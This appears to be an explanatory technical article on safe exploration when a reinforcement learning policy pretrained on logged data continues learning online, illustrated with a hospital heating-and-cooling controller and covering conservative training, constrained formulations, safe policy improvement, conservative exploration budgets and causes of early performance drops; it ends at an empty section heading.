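# Safe exploration when a policy trained offline begins learning online

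## What changes when a policy trained on records starts learning live

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by acting, observing what follows and adjusting. The program usually learns from live trials. Where trials are expensive or dangerous, engineers can first train it on a log of what an earlier controller or a human operator did, then let it continue learning in the real environment. Researchers call this offline-to-online reinforcement learning. Safe exploration is the problem of preventing harm during live learning, when learning something new often means taking an action whose consequences nobody has recorded.

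*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda with no experiments of its own, listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems. Its example was an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper noted that engineers often handle such dangers by hard-coding a response, as when a robot helicopter overrides its learned behaviour near the ground and climbs. That works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a program that runs a power grid. One remedy it listed was to build a starting policy from demonstrations and limit how far exploration strays from it. Offline-to-online methods do something similar, with logs instead of demonstrations.

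### The terms, in a hospital

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system. The existing controller probably wastes energy but keeps the building comfortable, and a learning program would have to save energy without making patients and staff uncomfortable while it learns. The details and figures about the hospital below are illustrative.

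A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the temperature of each ward, the weather outside, and the time of day. An *action* is a setting of the valves and fans for the next quarter of an hour. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here the energy saved compared with the old controller's usual consumption. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes at random with set probabilities. An *episode* is one complete run, here a day of 96 decisions, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for slightly less. A *critic*, or Q-function, is a learned estimate of the total future reward after taking an action in a state.

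Offline training means learning a policy from a fixed set of recorded interactions. The *behaviour policy* is whatever produced those records. In the hospital, it was the old controller together with the technicians who adjusted it by hand. Offline training produces the *pretrained policy*, which then acts in the building and keeps learning during the *online phase*, or fine-tuning. Engineers may also judge it against a *baseline policy*, an existing policy they already accept. In the hospital, this would naturally be the old controller.

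*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counts offline algorithms as inherently safe during training because they don't interact with the environment. The risk when live learning begins comes from errors that offline training leaves in the policy and the critic.

### Why offline training needs conservatism

To beat the behaviour policy, the new policy has to do something different from it, so offline training has to answer "what if" questions about actions that the log may not contain. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, locate the trouble in one term of the critic's training. Take a recorded step that led from state $s$, through action $a$, to state $s'$ with reward $r$. The training target for the critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ is

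$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1 and $a'$ is the action that the *new* policy would take in $s'$. The log contains $s'$. It need not contain $a'$ in that state, and an action that the records do not cover in a given state is an *out-of-distribution action*. For such an action the critic still produces a number, with no data to hold it in place.

Suppose the old controller always kept a heating valve between 30 and 70 per cent open in January. Ten settings outside that range would each save 80 kilowatt-hours, and the critic's errors on them are spread evenly between minus 20 and plus 20. The average error is about zero, but the policy picks the setting with the highest estimate, which will be close to 100. Choosing the maximum therefore produces an overestimate even when the errors aren't biased upwards, and that overestimate enters the training targets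 for earlier steps. In ordinary live learning, the policy would try that setting, the measured saving would be 80, and the estimate would fall. Offline, no new observation corrects the estimate, and the errors build up from one round of training to the next.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, isolated this effect with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They trained two learners at the same time, with the same algorithm and the same growing store of experience, but only one of them acted and added to the store. The other did much worse in every trial. When they gave a learner a million recorded steps from an expert, it soon drifted to actions that the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. These learners had no safeguard against the problem, so the results show why safeguards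 are necessary rather than how current methods behave. More data does not reliably solve the problem either. In an experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, a simulated running robot's return rose at first and then fell sharply as offline training went on, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall.

The general remedy is *conservatism*, also called pessimism. It means training that rates actions the data covers poorly as worse or more dangerous than the data alone would imply, or that keeps the policy close to the data. It takes three forms.

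Some offline methods train the critic to underestimate the reward that follows unfamiliar actions, so that the policy doesn't choose those actions because of an overestimate. The best-known method, conservative Q-learning, adds a term to the critic's training loss that lowers the values of actions outside the recorded data relative to those in it. It aims to keep the estimate of the policy's value below the true value.

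A **behaviour constraint** restricts the policy itself, through a penalty or a hard limit on its distance from the recorded actions. The method of Fujimoto and colleagues trains a separate model to propose actions resembling those in the log, then uses the critic to select among slightly adjusted versions of them. In the hospital, the valve would stay at or near settings that the old controller used. Levine and colleagues warn that the behaviour policy, and every policy close to it, may be much worse than the best policy that the same records could support.

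A *cost critic* estimates future cost or the probability of failure, rather than future reward as an ordinary critic does. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains one to overestimate the probability of failure by reversing the sign of the conservative Q-learning term. Before the agent takes each action, the method checks the critic's estimate and draws another action from the policy if the estimate is above a threshold.

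These forms protect against different things. If the hospital's reward counts only energy, a critic with lowered values guards against overestimated energy savings but not against cold wards. Bharadhwaj and colleagues likewise note that conservative Q-learning on its own might still lead to unsafe exploration.

### What the online phase adds

A pretrained policy meets new states as soon as it acts, even if nobody updates it. Its choices differ a little from the old controller's, so the building ends up in slightly different conditions, where the policy is less reliable. Levine and colleagues use a result about imitation to illustrate how fast this can compound. Suppose a policy learns from perfectly labelled examples and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in its records. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$.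 If it can also collect labelled examples from the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only as $H\epsilon$. With 96 decisions a day and an error rate of one in a thousand, the two terms come to about 9 and about 0.1. These are worst-case terms, not forecasts, but they help explain why a policy can look accurate on the log and still make many mistakes in the building.

The size of the shift depends on the records. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) finds that the shift is worse when the pretrained policy is much better than the behaviour policy, and when the log is narrow, as it is when a single policy generated it. Years of data from one well-tuned hospital controller would be narrow, however many rows the log had.

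The learning policy also explores, sometimes taking actions that its own estimates do not favour, because otherwise it would never discover better ones. Every live observation changes the critic, which in turn changes the policy. These effects combine in a toy example from Wang and colleagues, adapted here to the hospital. On a mild morning, the pretrained policy correctly runs the ventilation as usual. One day, while exploring, it shuts a ventilation unit down. The building enters a state that the log never contained, for which the critic's value is an arbitrary number left over from its initial settings. If that number is too high, the critic raises its estimate for shutting the unit down on a mild morning, and the policy begins to prefer that action. Performance falls and stays low until enough bad mornings have brought the estimates back down.

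Conservative training had not prevented this, because such methods give conservative estimates only for states in the dataset. The policy now gets the live correction that offline training lacked, but in this case it does so by running the hospital badly for a while. Researchers use the term *early drop* for a fall below the pretrained policy's level soon after live learning begins. Forbidding unfamiliar states altogether would avoid the drop, but it would also prevent most of the improvement that fine-tuning is meant to produce.

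A policy can therefore be low-risk when deployed and still become risky as it learns. If engineers test the pretrained policy on Monday and it passes, the result applies only to that version. By Friday the building is running on a different policy, whose estimates have been shaped by data collected since the test.

### The constrained problem, and four meanings of "safe"

Most work on safety in reinforcement learning gives harm its own account, separate from reward. Each step carries a cost $c$ as well as a reward $r$. In the hospital the cost could be the number of ward-hours outside the permitted temperature range. In the most common formulation that Wachi and colleagues review, the learner has to solve

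$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_r^t\, r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t\, c_t\Big] \le d,$$

that is, find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost per episode is at or below the *cost limit* $d$. The discounts $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_c$ play the same part as $\gamma$ above. A usual way of solving it is to merge the two sums into one objective, reward minus cost times a weight called the *Lagrange multiplier*, which training raises when cost is over the limit and lowers when it is not.

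The formula describes the policy that training should arrive at, but not the policies used along the way. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim for the required safety after convergence from those that also try to guarantee it during training. The Lagrangian algorithm in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, offers safety only as it converges to a solution. That is a weak assurance for a hospital, which has patients on its wards throughout training.

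Papers on learning policies use "safe" for at least four different properties.

One goal is to avoid an early drop in return. Wang and colleagues measure the drop as $(\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0)/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the pretrained policy's return and $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are the returns during fine-tuning. If the pretrained policy saves 100 kilowatt-hours a day and the worst day of learning saves 60, the figure is −0.4. Because the measure uses the worst return, it can't improve with more episodes, so a fair comparison of two methods needs runs of equal length.

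*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines learning as safe if every policy selected for execution keeps its expected cost within a limit. Individual episodes may still exceed that limit, as the paper states.

*Few failures during learning.* A failure is a yes-or-no event, such as a ward's temperature falling below 16 °C. Safety is measured by the number of failures or the probability of a failure per episode. Bharadhwaj and colleagues constrain this probability.

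Under a standard of no catastrophic failure, the constraint must hold with probability one, often at every step. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) connects this standard with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare.

A policy can meet any three of these four standards and fail the other. The table shows four hypothetical hospitals over 100 days of live learning, each of which breaks only one standard.

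| What happens in 100 days | Worst daily saving (pretrained policy: 100 kWh) | Average ward-hours out of range per day (limit: 2) | Days with a ward below 16 °C (tolerance: 1) | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On some days the policy heats and cools at the same time, which holds temperatures steady and wastes energy | **60** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ward is a degree too warm for three hours every day | 105 | **3** | 0 | 0 |
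| On five nights a random exploratory action turns off one ward's heating for eight hours | 100 | 0.4 | **5** | 0 |
| On one night an exploratory action cuts the heat to a water coil, which freezes, bursts and floods an operating theatre | 100 | 0.24 | 1 | **1** |

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps restrains rare events if it is tight enough. The probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the formulations. A limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps a day therefore caps the chance of any unsafe step that day at 1 per cent. A limit of two hours, or eight quarter-hour steps, does not constrain that chance, because no probability exceeds one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a suitable limit on cumulative cost as sufficient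 for a limit on probability but not equivalent to it. If the hospital has trouble on 1 per cent of days and the trouble lasts all 96 steps, it meets a 1 per cent limit on probability, but the expected number of unsafe steps a day is 0.96, far above 0.01.

The length of the learning period matters as much. If every policy that acts has a 1 per cent chance of failure per day, which is within its limit, and the days are independent, then 300 days of learning will produce three failures on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one.

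Avoiding every failure is harder still, and under some conditions impossible. Bharadhwaj and colleagues assume that the learner's only information about danger is a signal that a failure has just occurred. In that setting, a learner with no prior knowledge has to fail a few times to learn what failure is. Records can help if they contain failures, but the log of a careful hospital controller probably includes no burst coils, so a cost critic trained on it would have no example of the most important event. Outside knowledge, such as an engineer's rule about minimum water temperature, can fill that gap. A learned prediction can fill it only as far as the prediction is right. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), an offline-to-online method for robot manipulation, predicts the future failure cost of each action in its current state and hands control to a separate recovery policy unless that cost is below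 a threshold. It applies this check at every step, but a failure can still occur if the predicted cost is too low.

Stricter safety standards also tend to reduce performance. According to Wachi and colleagues, formulations that require safety with probability one are usually safer but achieve lower reward, so the choice depends on the application.

### What the different kinds of evidence can measure

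Mathematical proofs can bound the cost or the failure probability of every policy that acts during learning, including policies that nobody has run. The bounds are guaranteed only for environments that satisfy the proof's assumptions, and a real building may not. Simulation experiments can measure all four kinds of safety directly, over many repeated runs, because a simulated failure such as a burst coil causes no real damage. They are also well suited to finding out why performance falls, since researchers can change one part of the training and hold the rest fixed. However, they measure behaviour only in the simulator, which may differ from behaviour in a real building.

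Studies of testing budgets examine how to choose among several candidate policies before and during deployment, given an *evaluation budget*, the number of live trials allowed for testing them. They measure how good the chosen policy is after a given number of trials. Experiments on physical robots include worn parts, sensor noise and collisions that break things, but usually have too few trials to estimate the rate of a rare failure. Reports from working systems can cover months of full-scale operation and include the costs that operators care about. However, they seldom include an identical building that kept the old controller for comparison, and the operators decide what to publish.

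## What theory can guarantee while a policy is still learning

Proofs about safe learning give two kinds of guarantee. One applies before a new policy replaces an old one, and bounds the chance that the change makes performance worse. The other applies while a policy is acting and learning, and bounds how far its performance can fall below that of a baseline policy.

### Testing a policy before it takes over

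*Safe policy improvement* means replacing the old policy only when the recorded data show, with high confidence, that the new one is at least as good. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum expected return and an error rate $\delta$, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports that it found none. The probability that it returns a policy whose true expected return is below the minimum is at most $\delta$. In the paper's experiments, the minimum was an estimate of the old policy's return.

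The algorithm has to evaluate the new policy using episodes recorded under the old one. It does this by importance weighting, which multiplies each episode's return by the ratio of the probability of its choices under the new policy to their probability under the old policy. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed a way to compute a lower confidence bound on a policy's return from episodes recorded under other policies.

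The weights become extreme in long episodes. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely than the old one to make each of a hospital day's 96 recorded choices, that day gets a weight of $1.1^{96}$, or about 9,400. A few such days dominate the average, so the lower bound stays low until the log is very large. If a controller always makes the same choice in a given state, its log contains no trial of anything else. The weighted estimate is then too low for a policy that would choose differently, so a good policy may never pass.

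Testing several policies on the same records also raises the error rate. If two candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly, the chance that at least one does can reach 10 per cent. Thomas and colleagues therefore pick a single candidate using a fifth of the records, then test it once on the rest.

The number of records needed depends on how the algorithm computes the lower bound. In Mountain Car, a standard simulated driving task, the most cautious method certified an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with extra steps against overfitting. A method based on resampling the data needed as few as 50, but its true error rate can exceed $\delta$. In practice, the algorithms wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases in Mountain Car and never in the other two tests, a small grid and a marketing problem built from company data. All these methods assume that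 the environment stays the same, which would no longer be true if, for example, a hospital opened a new wing.

The guarantee also covers only one round of testing. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper's bound for repeated rounds. The chance of approving at least one unsafe policy over $k$ rounds is at most $k\delta$, not $2\delta$. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent and a new policy every week, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 weeks and no longer limits the risk. Testing at 0.25 per cent each week would keep the overall limit at 5 per cent over those 20 weeks, but each test would need more data. This matters for fine-tuning because it may change the policy after every episode.

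*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) is a recent version of the same idea. The learner can decline to decide in uncertain cases, and the baseline policy then decides for it. The combined policy replaces the baseline only if

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} - \hat V_{\text{base}} - z\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} > 0,$$

where the first two terms are the estimated values of the new policy and the baseline on $n$ held-out records, $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the estimated gain varies between records, and $z$ is larger when the permitted error rate is smaller. Suppose a new policy appears to save an extra 6 kilowatt-hours a day, with $\hat\sigma = 50$ and $z = 1.64$. With 100 test records the margin of error is 8.2 and the baseline stays. With 400 records it is 4.1 and the new policy takes over. The value of $z$ comes from the normal distribution, so the stated error rate is an approximation that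 improves as $n$ grows.

### Copying the old policy where records are thin

When the test covers the whole policy, one uncertain change can cause it to reject a policy with many good changes. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) decide separately for each action in each state whether the new policy may differ from the baseline. If the log contains fewer examples of an action in a state than a set threshold, the new policy must choose that action in that state exactly as often as the baseline does. It can optimise how often it chooses the other actions.

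Suppose that in some January state the old controller chooses a low valve setting 70 per cent of the time, a medium one 29 per cent and a high one 1 per cent. The log holds 140 examples of the low setting, 58 of the medium and 2 of the high, and the threshold is 20. Because the high setting falls below the threshold, the new policy must keep it at 1 per cent. It gives the other 99 per cent to whichever of the low and medium settings has the higher estimated value.

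Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is no worse than the baseline by more than a margin $\zeta$. Their starting point is an earlier result on how many records of every action in every state are enough for ordinary offline training to be safe in this sense:

$$N = \frac{8V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $\gamma$ is the discount. The main test used a grid of 25 squares with four moves, a discount of 0.95 and returns of at most 1. For a margin of 0.1 and a 5 per cent error rate, the formula gives about 8 million records for each move in each square.

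In the experiments, thresholds of 20 or less worked well. Laroche and colleagues repeated the procedure 100,000 times, with a new dataset each time, and averaged the results of the worst 1 per cent of runs. Ordinary offline training improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even with large datasets, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the log. The new method did at least as well as the baseline except when the threshold was low and the dataset very small. With thresholds of 20 or less, however, the theorem's bound on the loss is far larger than the largest possible return, so the evidence for safety is almost entirely experimental. Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that can reduce the probability of poorly recorded actions but never raise it. This variant has no safety proof, but it was safer than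 the proven version in most of their tests.

For larger problems, Laroche and colleagues replaced exact counts with a measure of how close a state is to recorded ones, and trained a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Standard training produced a policy much worse than the baseline. The modified version improved the average result at all thresholds of 1 and above, and the average of the worst 10 per cent of runs at thresholds of 8 and above. The guarantee doesn't cover this network because it holds only for finite tables of states.

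Two later papers relax the method's requirements. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the fixed threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows, and keeps a proof of safety. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) proves a guarantee for cases where the algorithm has to estimate the baseline from the log because nobody can write it down, as when people collected the data. That guarantee would suit the hospital, whose technicians often adjusted the old controller by hand.

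### A budget for exploration

Once a policy explores live, some episodes will probably earn less than the baseline would have. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, allow this within a budget. For episodes of fixed length, the condition after every episode $k$ is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b},$$

where $V^{\pi_j}$ is the expected return of the policy that ran in episode $j$, $V^{\pi_b}$ is the baseline's expected return, and $\alpha$ is the fraction that the operator is willing to lose. The algorithm meets the condition throughout learning with high probability.

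Suppose the baseline's return is 100 per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 90. Each baseline episode adds 10 to the budget. An exploratory episode might return 0, which would use 90 of the budget, so nine baseline episodes are needed to cover it. The total over those ten episodes would be 900, exactly 90 per cent of what the baseline would have achieved. As data accumulate, the learner can guarantee a higher return for its exploratory policy and needs fewer baseline episodes to cover it. If it can guarantee 80, it needs one, and if it can guarantee 90 or more, it needs none.

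Unused budget never expires. After 90 days on the baseline, the hospital would have accumulated 900, enough for ten consecutive days at zero without violating the condition on any of them.

The algorithm first finds an optimistic policy, the one that would do best if every uncertain quantity turned out favourably. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's return. If the budget covers this worst case, the algorithm runs the optimistic policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline. The condition applies to expected returns because, as Garcelon and colleagues point out, no algorithm could guarantee it for the rewards actually received, when even the best possible policy sometimes receives low rewards by chance.

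Going back to the baseline does not always rebuild the budget immediately. If an exploratory policy leaves the building cold, the old controller starts the next day from a state it would not have reached on its own, and it may do badly there too. The fixed-length version avoids this by starting every episode from the same state, which is impossible in a real building. For continuous operation, Garcelon and colleagues assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that under any policy the system eventually gets from any state to any other. This assumption excludes damage that the policy cannot undo, such as a burst coil.

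The guarantees also assume that the operator knows the baseline's average reward, which is reasonable for a controller with years of records. The algorithm can estimate that average instead, but it then has to be much more cautious.

Theorists usually measure the effect of such a constraint by *regret*, the total reward that a learner loses compared with running the best policy from the start. For continuous operation over $T$ steps, regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, as it does without the constraint, so the average loss per step still shrinks towards zero. Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated stock-control problem in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. The constrained algorithm never broke the condition in the first 15,000 steps, whereas the unconstrained one often did, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

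Much of the reward lost by imposing the condition is due to poor estimates of whether the learner has met it. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) showed this for bandits, simpler problems in which a choice earns a reward but does not affect later situations. An algorithm given exact knowledge of whether it met the condition lost hardly more reward than an unconstrained one. A version that relied on loose estimates ran the baseline for much longer and lost far more.

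The bandit paper also considers checking the condition only at fixed checkpoints, such as once a month. Before each choice, the algorithm works out whether it would still pass the next check if it ran the baseline from then on. This lets it explore first and make up the losses later. With a check every 30 days and the figures above, it could risk a zero on the first day, which would use 90 of the budget, because 29 baseline days would add 290. It could take up to three such days in a month. If the checks are far enough apart, the constraint adds nothing to the regret bound. The proof covers only bandits whose expected rewards are linear in known features, and the paper leaves full reinforcement learning to future work.

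### Guarantees for every episode and every step

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that runs has an expected return at or above a threshold. The constraint applies to each episode separately, so good episodes cannot offset bad ones.

The learner can still explore during part of an episode. The StepMix algorithm starts the day with the old controller and later switches to the learner's optimistic policy. It computes a pessimistic estimate for each possible switching time and finds the earliest one that meets the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90, and the estimate is 92 for switching at 8 p.m. but 88 for switching at 7.45 p.m. StepMix then tosses a fair coin to decide which policy makes the 7.45 decision, which brings the estimate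 to exactly 90. As data accumulate, the switch moves earlier, until the learner's policy runs the whole day.

Li and colleagues prove that this constraint adds little regret in the long run. Regret has one term that grows with the number of episodes at the best rate possible without any constraint, and an extra term that hardly grows. The extra term depends heavily on the margin between the baseline's return and the threshold. If the baseline's return is 100, raising the threshold from 90 to 99 cuts the margin from 10 to 1 and can make the extra term a hundred times larger.

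A second algorithm in the paper, EpsMix, tosses its coin once, at the start of each episode, and then runs either the baseline or the optimistic policy until the end. If the pessimistic estimates are 100 for the baseline and 0 for the optimistic policy, EpsMix can pick the optimistic policy one day in ten and still average 90. It meets the constraint on average over the coin toss, but on the days it picks the optimistic policy, the hospital runs a policy that may earn no reward.

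StepMix also leaves the outcome of each day to chance, since it guarantees an expected return. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, set a limit on costs that must hold at every step of every episode, however events turn out:

$$J_h^{\pi} \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\pi^\dagger} + h\,b.$$

Here $J_h^{\pi}$ is the learner's total cost up to step $h$, $J_h^{\pi^\dagger}$ is the total cost the existing policy would have incurred under the same conditions, and $\lambda$ and $b$ set the permitted excess. One motivating example is cooling in data centres, where rule-based controllers have long kept temperatures safe but may waste energy.

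The learner can't observe what the old controller would have cost that day, because the old controller wasn't running. To estimate this, it needs engineers to supply upper limits on how strongly a change in the action or the state can affect costs and later states. They also need to know that the old controller is stable, meaning that a small disturbance doesn't grow without limit. From this information, the algorithm calculates how far the next action can be from the old controller's choice. If the learner proposes an action outside that range, the algorithm substitutes the nearest permitted one. Staying close to the old controller early in the day generally leaves more freedom later.

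If the best policy lies outside the permitted range, the method can never reach it, so its average loss does not shrink to zero as it does under the budget or StepMix. In a simulation of scheduling computing jobs to reduce carbon emissions, the method never broke its limit, whereas ordinary and constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did.

If engineers overestimate how sensitive the system is, the guarantee still holds but permits fewer actions. If they underestimate it, the guarantee fails. Sudden thresholds are the hardest case. When a fraction of a degree decides whether a coil freezes, the cost jumps, and a sensitivity estimate high enough to cover that jump would leave the learner almost no freedom. The constraint also compares the learner's total cost with the old controller's, so the learner can still freeze a coil on a night when the old controller would have done so, and many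 low-cost hours can offset a high-cost one.

### What recorded data buy

Records of the old policy can also reduce the amount of live learning. In 2021 Xie and colleagues studied how much, in *Policy Finetuning*. Their learner starts with a reference policy that it can run and learn from, in an environment with a finite number of states. They proved that in the worst case any method needs at least

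$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3 S\,\min\{C^*, A\}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, including those in which it runs the reference policy. $H$ is the number of decisions per episode, and $S$ and $A$ are again the numbers of states and actions. The final policy's expected return can fall short of the best by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\Omega$ means "at least this many, up to a constant factor".

$C^*$ measures how well the reference policy covers what the best policy does. Each action in each state at each step has a ratio: the probability that the best policy reaches that state at that step and takes that action, divided by the same probability for the reference policy. $C^*$ is the largest of these ratios. It is 1 if the two policies are identical, and infinite if the best policy ever does something that the reference policy never does.

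One plan is to run only the reference policy, record what happens and train offline, which takes about $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Another is to ignore the reference policy and learn online from scratch, which takes about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. Surprisingly, the term $\min\{C^*, A\}$ in the lower bound means that no combination of the two can do much better in the worst case than whichever plan needs fewer episodes. If the hospital's controller has 20 actions and $C^*$ is 10, the operators would do best to leave the old controller in charge, keep recording and not explore. If $C^*$ is above 20, the old controller's records don't reduce the number of episodes needed in the worst case.

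Later work showed that combining offline and online data can help. The results are compatible because they use different measures of coverage. $C^*$ depends only on the worst gap. If the old controller's log covers everything the best policy does except its response to a rare heatwave, $C^*$ is infinite, and the bound shows no benefit from using any of the log. A learner could still save time by using the log for ordinary weather and exploring only during heatwaves. Xie and colleagues had already found such a gain when the reference policy covers the best one only up to a certain step in the episode. *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, from 2023, allows more general gaps, and its algorithm needs fewer samples than purely offline or purely online learning.

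*Hybrid RL* (2022) extends the guarantees beyond finite tables. It proves that a form of Q-learning trained on both logged and online data is efficient if the log covers a good policy and the environment has bounded bilinear rank, a simplifying structure.

These results concern how many episodes a method needs to find a good policy. They don't limit harm during learning, because a method can keep that number low by trying dangerous actions early. A regret bound, such as the one for the offline-to-online method Cal-QL, limits the total loss but allows it to occur as a single large drop in performance early on.

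The worst-case figures are also impractically large. For a hospital with 1,000 distinguishable states, 96 decisions a day and $C^*=10$, the expression gives 96 million days if the acceptable shortfall is a tenth of the maximum return. The constant it omits could make the true figure much smaller, and a real building is more regular than the hardest environment of that size, but the formula is no guide to how long a trial should last.

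Li and colleagues show that when no baseline policy is available, StepMix can use one learned offline. Its episode-wise guarantee still holds if the log contains enough episodes and the policy that produced it is itself above the threshold. The sufficient number of episodes grows as $H^5SA$ divided by the square of the safety margin, so halving the margin quadruples it. They tested this with logs of 5,000 and 8,000 episodes on a problem with five states, five actions and three decisions per episode.

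### From reward to physical harm

Most of these guarantees concern reward, so they don't protect the wards from cold if the reward counts only energy. Operators could subtract a penalty for cold wards from the reward, but then enough saved energy would offset the penalty.

Some algorithms have proven limits on harm during learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the probability of failure. Li and colleagues compare StepMix with two earlier algorithms, DOPE and OptPess-LP, which can keep any chosen expected cost within its limit in every episode, with high probability. DOPE and OptPess-LP both need a baseline policy known to satisfy the limit, and both apply to small, finite environments. Their proven regret bounds are also higher than StepMix's, by a factor that grows with episode length and the number of states.

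In a simulated comparison with four states and two actions, both algorithms began by running the baseline. DOPE started exploring before any other method but lost much more reward than StepMix. OptPess-LP was still running the baseline when the experiment ended.

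## Simulation experiments on why performance falls when live learning begins

Early drops in performance are easy to produce in simulation. Wang and colleagues trained policies offline for three simulated robots, using logs of different quality, and then continued training them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm. With two of the robots, every policy fell to roughly the level of random behaviour before it recovered. With the third, the policies that started out best lost the most. All of the policies eventually did better than SAC trained from scratch, but a hospital would have had to go through the near-random phase first.

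Wang and colleagues sort the published explanations into three groups. The first is forgetting, in which updates on live data can overwrite what a neural network learned from the log, because the network keeps everything it has learned in the same weights. The second is distribution shift, in which the live data differ from the log and the critic's errors on unfamiliar data enter its training targets. The third is that offline training leaves wrong values in the critic, which the policy starts to act on once live learning begins. Some experiments suggest that these values are too low, and others that they are too high.

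### Estimates that are too low

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, trace the drop to conservative training itself. They study conservative Q-learning (CQL), which trains a critic $Q_\theta$ by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim D}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'\sim D}\Big[\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a'))\big)^2\Big].$$

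Here $D$ is the log, $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\theta$ denotes the critic's weights. The last term is ordinary critic training, except that the later estimate comes from $\bar Q$, a slightly older copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady.

The bracketed term makes the critic conservative. It is the critic's average estimate for the actions that the policy would choose in recorded states, minus its average estimate for the actions in the log. Suppose that in some January state the critic values the policy's preferred valve setting at 90 and the recorded setting at 70. The bracket is then 20, and with $\alpha=5$ it adds 100 to the loss. Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the 90 or raising the 70. If the policy chooses the same actions as those in the log, the two averages are equal and the penalty is zero.

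This objective does not specify how far the penalty should lower the value estimates. Each target includes an estimate for a later step, so when the penalty lowers a value late in an episode, the estimates for earlier steps also fall.

Nakamoto and colleagues observed this drop in performance on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in a bin, with a second object as a distraction and a reward only for success. Four offline methods reached about half the maximum return. Three of them then improved slowly. The fourth, CQL, lost what it had learned as soon as the online phase began, and used a large amount of live interaction to recover. Throughout offline training, the average estimate from CQL's critic had been far below the true value. It rose sharply when live data arrived, and the policy recovered while the estimates were rising to the true range.

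An example with one decision shows why low estimates can reduce performance. The pretrained policy's preferred action is worth 10, but the critic estimates it at 2. All other actions have estimates below 2, so the policy still picks the right one. While exploring, it tries an action worth 5, and live data raise that action's estimate to the correct value of 5. That is now the highest estimate, so the policy switches and its return falls from 10 to 5. It recovers when it tries the old action again and that action's estimate rises to 10.

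The example leaves out that the pretrained policy takes its preferred action more often than any other, so live data should also correct the estimate for that action. Whether performance drops depends on which estimate rises first. With thousands of mediocre actions to explore and a network that generalises imperfectly between them, the estimate for one of them may well overtake that of the preferred action, but the argument doesn't prove that this must happen.

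### A floor under the estimate

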